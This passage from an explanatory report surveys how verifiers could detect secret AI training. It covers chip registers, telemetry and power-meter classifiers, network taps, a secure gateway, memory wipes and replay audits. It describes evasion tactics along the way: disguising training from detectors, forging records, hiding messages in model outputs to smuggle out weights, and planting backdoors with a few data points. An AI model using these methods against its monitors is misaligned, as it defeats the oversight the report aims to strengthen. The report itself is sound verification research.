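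In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% is 20,000 and 1.5% is 300,000. The table assumes that each can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, and that the whole hidden stock works efficiently on one training run.

| Hidden stock | Basis | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.1% of the world stock | 14 days | 145 days |
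| 300,000 | 1.5% of the world stock | 23 hours | 10 days |
| 660,000 | Epoch's median for smuggled chips | 11 hours | 4 days |

Even in the most favourable case, a violator could therefore secretly complete a training run above the EU's threshold in about two weeks. A treaty that banned all such training could not rely on chip tracking alone. In practice a secret run would take longer, because the violator would have to gather chips from many owners and might keep them in separate places to avoid attention.

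Plan A has the less demanding aim of keeping any hidden project far behind the declared ones. A fixed hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total as factories send new chips to monitored sites. For example, 300,000 chips are 1.5% of 20 million but only 0.15% of 200 million. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's conclusion that a state using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

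That conclusion depends on what the hidden project learns from everyone else. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, and the project obtained the new algorithms, its 20,000 chips could do as much after three years as about 450,000 could today. A single number of years also understates the uncertainty in the estimate. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

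### Registration and surveillance

Several critics of Plan A called its chip controls a step towards a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds by comparing them to US controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that sell them must register with the government and accept inspections. Plan A would put similar duties on chip factories, their customers and data centres, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The post concedes that drug controls cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and sometimes severe shortages, but argues that they have not made the country a dystopia.

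The comparison with pharmacies is fair for the register itself. Pharmacies must enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can consult, so the system records individual patients. A chip register could be less intrusive, recording only the company that runs the data centre. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones fall well outside the rules.

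That boundary might move if production of consumer hardware grows. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to use secretly. If production were heading for about twice its present level, Plan A would consider capping output or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

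The comparison fails for other parts of the plan. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in the data centres, while drug inspectors have no such power over another country's medicines. It would also forbid companies to train new models whose weights anyone can download, leaving users of new models dependent on monitored sites. The critical essay *AI 2040* objects to devices that would give governments physical access to the text passing between users and AI systems. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of users' requests, but the essay finds no mechanism that would hold a government to this.

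In the discussion below the essay, a member of the AI Futures team replied that the plan would still work with far more of these unrecorded services and without the ban on open models. If so, a government could know where the chips are without being able to read users' prompts. The privacy risk would then depend on how verifiers check what the chips compute.

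## Monitoring data centres from outside the chips

After finding a data centre and counting its chips, a verifier still has to learn what the chips compute. Cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour, already hold some of the evidence in their billing records. To learn more, the verifier would have to put meters on the power supply, attach devices to the data cables, or regularly pause the machines to erase their memory. None of these methods needs a new kind of chip, so a verifier could add them to existing data centres.

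### Cloud records and customer checks

Cloud companies must know who rented which chips, and for how long, to bill their customers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they also record power draw, network use and how the chips are connected, to improve their service and detect fraud. A provider could therefore add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Under the earlier assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours.

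The connections matter because chips can train a large model together only if they exchange data quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. About 100,000 H100s can perform 10^20 operations per second at their peak. A company with as many chips on slower connections would not have had to report them.

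The order also made American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Proposed "know your customer" rules, modelled on those for banks, would require providers to find out who ultimately owns the company renting the chips, who runs it, and what it plans to do with the chips.

A developer can prevent any one provider from counting its full chip use by renting from several. If it divided the 20 million chip-hours of the earlier example equally among four providers, each would count about 5 million, which is less than the 5.6 million that correspond to the EU's threshold. The providers would have to combine their records to find the total, and their current systems do not do this. A developer that owns its data centres does not appear in any cloud provider's records.

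An honest provider's records show how many chips each customer could use, which sets an upper limit on that customer's training compute. They do not show whether the customer trained a model or served one.

### Recognising training from a chip's behaviour

Training and inference put different loads on a chip, and a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones) can detect the difference. Classifiers using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The paper reported no known systematic test of such classifiers against customers who disguised their work, as of April 2026.

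Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they collected nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Collecting the readings does not slow the chip, and they contain nothing from the model or its data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, a classifier using these readings separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training, so a provider running 1,000 non-training jobs could expect about 30 false alarms.

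The researchers then acted as both evaders and monitors for five rounds. As evaders, they mixed training with inference, slowed the chips down, or imitated cryptocurrency mining. As monitors, they retrained the classifier on the new disguises after each round. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. These tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. When retrained on the other disguises but not the one being tested, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the attacks.

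Disguises that spread training over several chips worked much less well. The retrained classifier caught at least 99.6% of them, even when it had not seen the method before. Chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns, which the evader also has to hide. This is encouraging for a verifier because large runs need thousands of chips, although the tests used no more than eight at a time.

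A cloud customer cannot easily alter the readings, because the provider controls the machine that collects them. But a company that owns its data centre could report invented readings, or old ones from a job that followed the rules. The verifier would need protections inside the chip to rely on that company's readings.

Even if nobody has tampered with the readings, a classifier shows only that a chip was probably training a model. The verifier would still need to get the developer's records and rerun parts of the training they describe to find out which model it was and whether the rules allowed the training.

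### Power meters

A verifier can measure a chip's electricity supply instead of relying on the chip's own readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training this way, but researchers have since estimated the rate for a meter on a whole building and for a probe on a single chip.

According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how AI computing affects power grids, a data centre that trains a model resembles a steady industrial load from hour to hour. Its power use fluctuates from second to second because, in each training step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, a cycle that takes about a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because users' requests arrive at random.

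Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pulse in simulated readings from a building's power meter. The pulse's frequency drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking signals that drift in this way. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings. It needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

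The method also raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods, which would mean about three a day at an honest data centre. For longer observations, the researchers therefore combined the results of many periods, aiming to raise a false alarm at no more than one in a thousand honest data centres.

They tried eight ways to hide the pulse, and only large variations in the amount of work per step made much difference. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the combined test still caught 87% of the runs. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped however long the verifier watched. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so a small test model needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for large models, the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example would need almost 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

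These results come from a computer model of a data centre, and the researchers had no measurements from a real one to check the model's inference load. Their method detects a regular pulse, but some legitimate work also produces one, such as large batches of inference that start together. The method would miss training that avoids synchronised steps. An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge with each step, so that the meter records a flat load. Grid operators may want such batteries anyway, to protect the grid from sudden swings. The verifier could then place a meter between the batteries and the chips.

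A probe inside the server is more intrusive but gives far more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) describe clamping one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recording 10 million readings a second. From five seconds of data, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. Training was distinguishable mainly by the dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

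Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught this one 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during the update raised the rate to at least 98%. Because the researchers wrote the rule for this disguise, the improvement is little evidence of how well the detector would work on others. To use the method on a large scale, a verifier would need probes inside many servers and probably inspectors on site to guard them.

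Power readings can justify an inspection, but they don't identify the model or give a reliable figure for its training compute. At a site with permission to fine-tune small models, that work might trigger an alarm every day. The verifier would have to replay some of the recorded work to see whether the operator had stayed within its permission.

### Network taps

Data cables carry more specific evidence than power cables, including prompts, answers, training data and weights. A network tap could record this traffic without showing its contents to the verifier. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes a procedure with these steps:

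1. The operator declares what its chips are running.
2. A tap copies the traffic on a cable. On many optical fibres, a splitter can divert part of the light without delaying the data.
3. The tap hashes each piece of data, adds the time and a digital signature, and sends the result to the verifier as a commitment.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.

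The operator then loads the requested data into a guarded computer cluster of the kind described earlier, as both *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* propose. The cluster checks that the data matches the hashes and is consistent with the declaration. The operator has to keep all the data because it cannot know in advance which data the verifier will request.

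A tap hashes traffic that travels in packets, each with a header that contains addresses and other delivery information. Operators don't usually store headers for long, so they could not later reproduce a hash that included them. The tap therefore has to strip the headers before hashing, or the operator has to store the headers too, which according to Cankaya roughly triples the storage needed.

The cost depends mainly on which cables the verifier taps. Traffic between the data centre and the outside world is fairly light, while chips in different racks exchange enormous amounts of data.

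| Position of the tap | What passes through it | Amount captured | Estimated share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside world | Prompts, answers and commands from staff | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Training data, weights and checkpoints | Everything, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between racks or groups of racks | Changes to the weights during training, and intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

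Cankaya calculates the outside traffic from the output of a language model. A group of 256 chips might generate 385,000 tokens a second. Including the formatting that online services add to each token, this is less than 1 gigabit per second, or about 600 gigabits per second for a data centre with 200,000 chips. Even if the true traffic were 100 times greater, the tapping equipment would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a large data centre built by xAI.

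Taps between racks cost more and also face a physical obstacle. Chips within a rack often communicate over copper wires, whose signals are harder to split than light, so the verifier would need help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, so an entire training run could take place inside one group without crossing a tap between groups.

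All these costs are desk estimates, and nobody has yet demonstrated the full system. However, the German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record and time its trading traffic.

If the verifier has covered every cable, the hashes give it a complete record that the operator cannot later change, but they don't show whether a piece of data was an answer to a customer or a fragment of a secretly trained model. To tell the two apart, someone has to replay the declared work and check whether it produces the same data.

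### The Oxford secure gateway

An operator could also hide messages inside normal-looking traffic by encoding them in the gaps between packets, in unused parts of the headers, or in the wording of a model's answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a gateway through which all traffic entering or leaving the data centre would pass.

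The gateway would hold packets for a few milliseconds and release them on a fixed schedule, which would remove most messages hidden in their timing. It would also replace any header values the sender can normally choose. Some replacements have to be random to protect the connection from hackers, but whoever chose them could use them to send messages. The operator and the verifier would therefore each commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

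The gateway would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the verifier. Splitters on the fibres would let each side see, but not change, what the other's equipment was sending. The operator could recalculate the hashes from its own copy of the data, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied.

Messages hidden in a model's answers are much harder to remove. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change which token a model produces, so a replay has to allow some mismatches. By the paper's estimate, an operator could use this allowance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days.

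That estimate is a worst case in assuming that every chip is fully busy and that the operator controls all the answers, but it also assumes that replay works. Without replay, a gateway would keep a good record of the theft but do little to prevent it, because the operator could send any tokens it liked. At about 17 bits per token, the same 1 TB would take only about 20 minutes to send.

Nobody has built the gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. The researchers expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The design depends on guards, cameras or other physical checks to ensure that the data centre has no hidden cable or radio link.

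### Bandwidth limits

A verifier could also restrict traffic, rather than only record it, to make ordinary training impractical. During training, racks constantly share the weight changes each has calculated. Plan A, the US–China scenario described earlier, would remove the fast network that carries these changes between racks. It would keep the slower network for prompts and answers but limit its speed.

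Suppose the limit is 10 MB per second for each rack. An update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is 1 TB. Sending it would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, whereas in ordinary training the racks share a new update every few seconds or less.

Text needs far less capacity. At the rate in Cankaya's example, a rack of 32 chips generates about 48,000 tokens a second, or 0.2 MB at four bytes per token. The usual formatting would raise this to 12 MB, slightly over the limit, so the operator would have to add the formatting after the text leaves the monitored racks. A service that generates video would need a much higher limit, which would also let updates through faster.

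Developers can weaken the limit's effect by using training methods that need less communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares a compressed summary of what changed. The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, shared updates once every 30 steps and compressed them about 146-fold. For a model with a trillion parameters at four bytes each, the same compression would reduce an update to 27 GB, which takes about 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. If 30 steps took five minutes, the limit would make training about ten times slower, which some violators might accept.

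These methods might not work as well for the largest models. Covenant-72B used about 20 copies, while a violator with a large data centre might have to coordinate thousands. Fine-tuning is a more immediate gap, because a LoRA update that covers 0.1% of a trillion-parameter model is only 1 GB at one byte per parameter, and a rack could send it in 100 seconds.

A bandwidth limit can be enforced without access to the operator's secrets and without recognising which workloads are training. It proves only that the data entering or leaving each rack did not exceed a certain amount. Replay would still be needed to determine whether that data was text or pieces of a training update.

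### Memory wipes

A rack that can't send updates quickly could still train a model alone and store the changes in its own memory. Regular memory wipes would erase those changes. After each wipe, the operator would load an approved model and resume serving customers.

A "proof of secure erasure" can give the verifier evidence that the wipe took place. The verifier supplies random numbers, and the operator fills the machine's memory with them. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a machine that has stored them all has no room for anything else. To check that they are all stored, the verifier asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. The operator has to fill all the memory at the same time, or it could move hidden data from one disk to another during the wipe.

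Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early tests of this method. Sending enough random numbers to fill 500 TB of memory and storage in a rack would take two to three hours over a standard 400-gigabit link. The engineers therefore sent a short starting value from which the machine calculated the numbers. This made cheating possible, since the machine could discard the numbers and recalculate them on request.

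To prevent this, the engineers made each number depend on a long series of earlier ones and set a one-millisecond deadline for the reply. The processor in their test could do about 41,000 of the necessary calculations in that time. They stored only numbers that would take at least 65,536 calculations to rebuild, so a machine that had discarded them would miss the deadline.

The precaution makes the wipe slow, because the machine must calculate many intermediate numbers for each one it keeps. Wiping 130 GiB of memory by the original method would have taken about 61 hours. The engineers then divided the memory into small chunks, each with its own shorter series. This cut the estimated time for a tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips to 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

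Disks take much longer to wipe. Filling a 1 TB disk took about 95 minutes because its write speed fell sharply after the first 12 GiB. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take more than 24 hours. Amodo Design scaled up both GB200 figures from smaller tests and has not reported wiping a GB200 system. It plans to try writing to several disks at once, wiping only part of each system at a time, and keeping the disks outside the trays.

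The wiping program can never wipe all of a machine's memory, because it needs some to run. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, it wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory, as well as an attached disk. The engineers expect to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on a large system, but have not yet shown this. A violator with 1,000 trays that each kept 1 GiB could still preserve about 1 TB, enough for a complete update to a trillion-parameter model. Network switches also contain memory that the tests did not cover.

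A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 3% of a machine's time. Reloading a 1 TB model afterwards would take 28 hours at 10 MB per second, so the operator would need a separate, faster connection to a store of approved weights. The verifier would have to make sure that nothing else came through that connection.

A successful wipe proves only that a machine held almost nothing but the verifier's numbers at one moment. To check what the machine did between wipes, the verifier would still have to record the traffic and replay samples of it.

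## Re-running parts of a training run

Power meters and network taps can show that a data centre probably trained a model. A verifier needs the developer's records to learn which model the training produced and what data, code and compute it used, and can check those records by re-running parts of the training.

### Early schemes

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic record for such re-runs. Each training step processes one batch of data and then adjusts the weights. The developer saves the weights every k steps and logs its settings, the data used at each step and a hash of that data. A verifier later re-runs some of the intervals between saves and measures how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones. According to the summary in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the verifier chooses the intervals in which the weights changed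 most, because honest training usually changes them gradually.

Re-running parts of a training run was originally meant to prove that somebody had done the work of training a model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to rules on large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would read the logs of a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce the training run that each hash came from. The inspectors could then repeat parts of that run. An undeclared run would still leave hashes on the chips. The scheme needs chips whose owners cannot switch off or falsify the logging.

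Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed a test called Proof-of-Training-Data that takes less computation than re-running training, because the verifier only has to run the model. A model tends to predict text slightly better just after training on it, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer says it had just been trained on. But the test can miss undeclared data, because the declared data would still show the effect if the developer had added more.

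Researchers have since found ways to forge records that pass the checks in early schemes. To counter this, later designs lock the records before the verifier picks segments at random, and they allow less room for mismatches.

### The procedure

A present-day scheme would run roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer sends the verifier hashes of the training code, the settings, the starting weights, the random seeds and the data in the order the model will see it.
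2. During training, the developer saves the complete state at regular intervals and sends a hash of each one.
3. After training, the developer identifies the last state as the finished model, and the verifier closes the list of hashes.
4. The verifier draws segments at random, each running from one saved state to the next.
5. The developer hands over the two states and the data between them, and the verifier checks all of it against the hashes.
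6. The verifier loads the earlier state, runs the committed code on the data, and compares the result with the later state.
7. If they disagree, the developer must explain why, or the verifier treats the record as false.

Besides the weights, the complete state in *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) includes the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, the position in the schedule of settings, the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the dataset. If any one of these is missing, an honest replay could diverge from the original run.

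The verifier also needs to check the starting weights. If they came from an earlier, undeclared run, every later segment would replay correctly even though the declared compute was far too low. For a model trained from scratch, the verifier can regenerate the random starting weights from the seed. For a fine-tuned model, it also has to examine the history of the original model.

A dishonest developer could also hide information in the training code. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a program containing all the training data would not need a dataset, so their system measures the program's size.

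### What a replay costs and what it catches

If the developer divides the earlier example, a run of about 20 million chip-hours, into 10,000 equal segments, each covers about 12 minutes of work on 10,000 chips. Replaying 300 of them takes 3% of the run's computation, or about 600,000 chip-hours, which would occupy a cluster of 1,000 similar chips for 25 days.

If 100 of the 10,000 segments are false, the sampling formula gives the verifier about a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 3%.

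How much this matters depends on the rule. A single segment contains 0.01% of the run's compute, so it makes almost no difference to whether the run exceeds a compute threshold. But that is still 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than twice the earlier estimate for fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek's reasoning examples. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Sampled replay is therefore much better at confirming the size of a run than at ruling out a small amount of forbidden data.

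Storage limits how finely the developer can divide the run. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the weights and two running averages take up 4.8 TB at four bytes per number, so saving 10,000 such states takes 48 petabytes. Dividing the run into 1,000 segments would reduce this to 4.8 petabytes, but replaying 300 segments would then mean repeating 30% of the run.

### Why honest replays differ

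These calculations assume that an honest replay gives the recorded result. On ordinary AI hardware it often doesn't, because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

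A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the partial sums in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues describe several other reasons a re-run may not match the original. Some chips multiply and add in one operation with one rounding, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different numbers on different kinds of chip. Changing the number of machines in a cluster can change the order in which the model sees its data.

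Many software packages have a "deterministic" mode, but it only makes results repeatable on one machine. The same program may still give a different result on another type of chip. Each training step starts from the previous step's result, so small differences carry forward, and after many steps the verifier may be unable to tell them from the effects of a small fraud.

### Forcing identical results

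One response is to control the calculations so that every honest replay gives the same result to the last bit. In the method of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), the developer calculates with more precision than the model needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor with a different chip then follows the recorded rounding decisions.

Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, instead wrote a library called RepOps that performs every sum in the same order on all supported hardware. Larger matrix multiplications took less than 30% longer with RepOps than with standard methods, but training a language model with a billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 chip took about 60% longer.

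Verde uses this library to settle disputes. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies. If their final models differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the interval in which they first disagreed. The companies rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints until the referee finds the exact step where they diverged, and then the operation within it. The referee performs that one operation and sees who got it wrong. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the companies rerun less than 6% of the training, and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

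This works if at least one company is honest, but if all of them collude on the same false result, the referee has no dispute to settle. Somebody also has to repeat the entire run, which would take another 20 million chip-hours in the example, and a developer would be unlikely to give a rival the data and code to do it. If a replay of one segment failed, the developer and the verifier could still use the search to find the operation where their results diverged.

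Gensyn has since trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters, Open-1B, in this way. Anyone can repeat any step of its pre-training on a single Nvidia GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits. The company published the dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so that many volunteers can each check a small part of the run. A developer that keeps its model secret could not use volunteers, but a verifier would still benefit from being able to replay a large cluster's work on a much smaller one.

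Exact agreement makes the final comparison easy, since any difference means something went wrong. But an undetected chip fault would also cause the test to fail, and the developer has to use the slower calculations throughout the run. If the 60% applied to the run in the example, it would add 12 million chip-hours, 20 times as many as replaying 300 segments would take.

### Tolerating a measured difference

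The alternative is to let the developer train normally and measure how much honest replays differ. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the same honest training steps on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They compared gradients, the numbers the training software uses to work out how to change each weight. Fraud shows more clearly in gradients than in weights, because later processing can shrink its traces before they reach the weights.

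Proof-of-Learning combines all the differences into one distance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that many sets of weights can lie within the same distance of the correct weights. A large change to a few weights may also barely affect the distance. OVIG instead sorts the differences by size and sets a separate limit at each of many percentiles. In the deployed system, each limit is three times the value found in honest replays.

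Su and colleagues then tried several frauds on language and image models. They left out a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with lower precision than declared, or altered part of the input. OVIG rejected every affected interval. In a harder test, the attacker knew OVIG's limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as those limits allowed. The attack changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, when there was no check, and none of them under OVIG's limits.

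The same attack shows why one overall distance is a poor test. The attack failed when the researchers compared Qwen3-4B's weights by distance after every step, but it succeeded every time when they compared them only after 2,000 steps, because the tolerance had to grow with the length of the interval. Proof-of-Training-Data did not restrain the attacker at all. Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the attack either, since the manipulated models' accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

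OVIG also rejects some honest work. When the researchers reused limits from one dataset on another, it wrongly rejected 1.1% of intervals, which would mean about three false alarms in a sample of 300. A developer that substantially changed its hardware or training method might need new limits, and the verifier would have to make sure the developer did not influence them.

The detection rates apply only to intervals that the verifier replays. In Su and colleagues' cost calculation, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals, and a five-member committee checks 25 of them. A fraud in one interval would go undetected 95% of the time. To discourage fraud, the contractor pays a deposit of about $500, which it loses if a check fails. That might deter a company doing a small fine-tuning job, but it would not deter a state that wanted a forbidden model.

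The researchers calculated that, for the same job, replay with recorded rounding decisions would add 4.75 times as much computing as OVIG and need over 1,000 times as much storage.

### Checking during the run

In Liu and Sharma's method, the developer's own machines do most of the work. Their program fingerprints the weights before and after every training step by multiplying them by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. It adds these fingerprints, along with hashes of the data, to a signed chain. After recording a step's result, the program decides at random whether to repeat the step immediately and compare the results, and it does this for about 1% of steps. The verifier does not repeat any training. It reads the finished chain, checks that the finished model matches it, and can also use it to check whether a particular text was in the training data.

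Replaying steps on the hardware that did the training avoids most of the problems caused by differences between chips. It also keeps the training method private, although the verifier sees the starting weights and the finished model. In tests, the program caught nearly all substitutions, additions and removals of data on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But a single altered step would have only about a 1% chance of being replayed.

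The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If a developer crafted a change to the weights that the fingerprint missed, the replay could easily miss it too, because it would compare only the optimiser's state and one randomly chosen weight. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes for a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint detected every attempt they report.

A larger difficulty is that the developer controls the computer on which the checking program runs. Liu and Sharma obscure the program's code and assume that the developer cannot copy or alter its behaviour. They describe some of their defences against tampering as "best-effort". Such defences may be adequate for a public ranking of research models, which is their main application, but a government verifying another state's training would need stronger protection.

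### Choosing which steps to replay

Xia and colleagues try to replay the steps where fraud is most likely. For each step, the developer reports the loss (the model's prediction error) and the size of the change to the weights. Once the developer can no longer change these reports, the verifier ranks the steps by how unusual they look. It draws 80% of its sample from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from the remaining steps. The verifier judges each sampled step by replaying it, and does not treat an unusual report as proof of fraud.

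In one test, five steps out of 100 used a learning rate four times too high, which made the weights change too much. To have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of these steps, the verifier needed 12 samples, compared with 37 for an even draw. This cut the time for a complete audit by 49%. When the fraud was skipping five updates, none of those steps looked unusual. The verifier then needed 46 samples, and the audit took 38% longer than with an even draw.

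The researchers chose these sample sizes knowing where the frauds were, which a real verifier would not know. A dishonest developer could also smooth its reports to make a false step look normal. Sampling evenly is probably safer against a capable opponent.

ReplayAudit also shows that the amount of computation needed for replay depends on more than the number of steps sampled. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers planted three frauds in 100 steps of fine-tuning, and the verifier selected ten steps to check. It rejected a false report at the eighth step it checked. By then it had repeated 34 steps, because each check had to start from a checkpoint and sometimes needed the preceding interval as well. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

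### Distance from frontier scale

The experiments so far used models much smaller than those that the rules are meant to cover.

| System | Largest training test | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verde | All weights of a 1-billion-parameter model | About 60% more time, plus a second full run |
| OVIG | Mainly 25 million weights of a 4-billion-parameter model | 14.3% more computing, estimated for a million steps |
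| Training Witnesses | All weights of a 2-billion-parameter model | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| ReplayAudit | Small added weights (LoRA) on a 14-billion-parameter model | 13–50% more time for a 7-billion-parameter model, before any replay |

Liu and Sharma measured overhead in runs of 100 million tokens on two GPUs. The run with their largest model used about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one 30-millionth of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run in the example. ReplayAudit reproduced 2,100 steps exactly with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only on matching chips and software. The largest of these models used 64 GiB of memory, which fits on one large GPU.

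At frontier scale, a verifier would have to reproduce work split across thousands of chips, including the order in which the chips combined their results. Machines also fail and rejoin during a long run. Donaghy and colleagues designed Open-1B's data order and communication to stay the same when the number of machines changes, but nobody appears to have tested such a method on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

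### Runs outside the record

Replay can show that the declared run took place, but it cannot reveal a run that has no record, and neither can any other method that samples the developer's own records.

It can make compute accounting more accurate, however, because a replay also shows how many chip-hours a segment needs. If the developer attributes 65 million chip-hours to a pre-training run, and replays on the same type of chip imply that it needed only 50 million, then 15 million are unaccounted for. Some of that time may have been lost to crashes and restarts, for which the developer should have logs.

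Nor does a successful replay mean that the run was allowed, so somebody still has to inspect the declared dataset.

### Secrets seen during a replay

To repeat a segment, the verifier's computer must hold the model's weights, the training code and some of the data. In OVIG and ReplayAudit, the auditor receives all of these. That could work for a client checking its own contractor, but not between rival states.

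Scher and Thiergart propose repeating parts of the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order". The data centre could not be very small, because the 4.8 TB state of the 400-billion-parameter model would alone fill the memory of 60 H100 chips.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that reduces the amount one computer has to hold. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps, and the developer saves the numbers that enter and leave each block. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner, then replays one block at a time and reports to the verifier only whether the results agree. The weights never leave the developer's side. The verifier must trust this environment, and the design does not cover attacks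 on it. AFTUNE also accepts small rounding differences, so the verifier must choose a tolerance that leaves little room for fraud.

### Reinforcement learning and live environments

All these experiments trained on fixed datasets, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data. A verifier who repeated a segment from the beginning would have to reproduce every attempt the model made, and one different token early in an attempt can change everything after it. The many machines that generate attempts run at different speeds, so the attempts that enter each update may also depend on which machines finished first.

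Tools and human raters make exact repetition even harder. A model that searches the web during training may get different results a week later. A program it tests may depend on a server that has since changed, and a person who rated its answers may not give the same ratings twice.

The developer could save every attempt, tool response and score, then supply them to the replay as if they were an ordinary dataset. The verifier could confirm that the recorded material produced the new weights, but not that the material was genuine. It could check some of the attempts by running the saved model again on the same prompts. For responses from outside the data centre, hashes from a network tap would show whether the developer had altered them after they arrived. Checking responses from tools inside the data centre would require taps on the internal cables too. Those taps could still miss a score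 that a program calculated on the same machine as the model, because the score might never cross a cable.

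## Checking which model is deployed and that chips are not training

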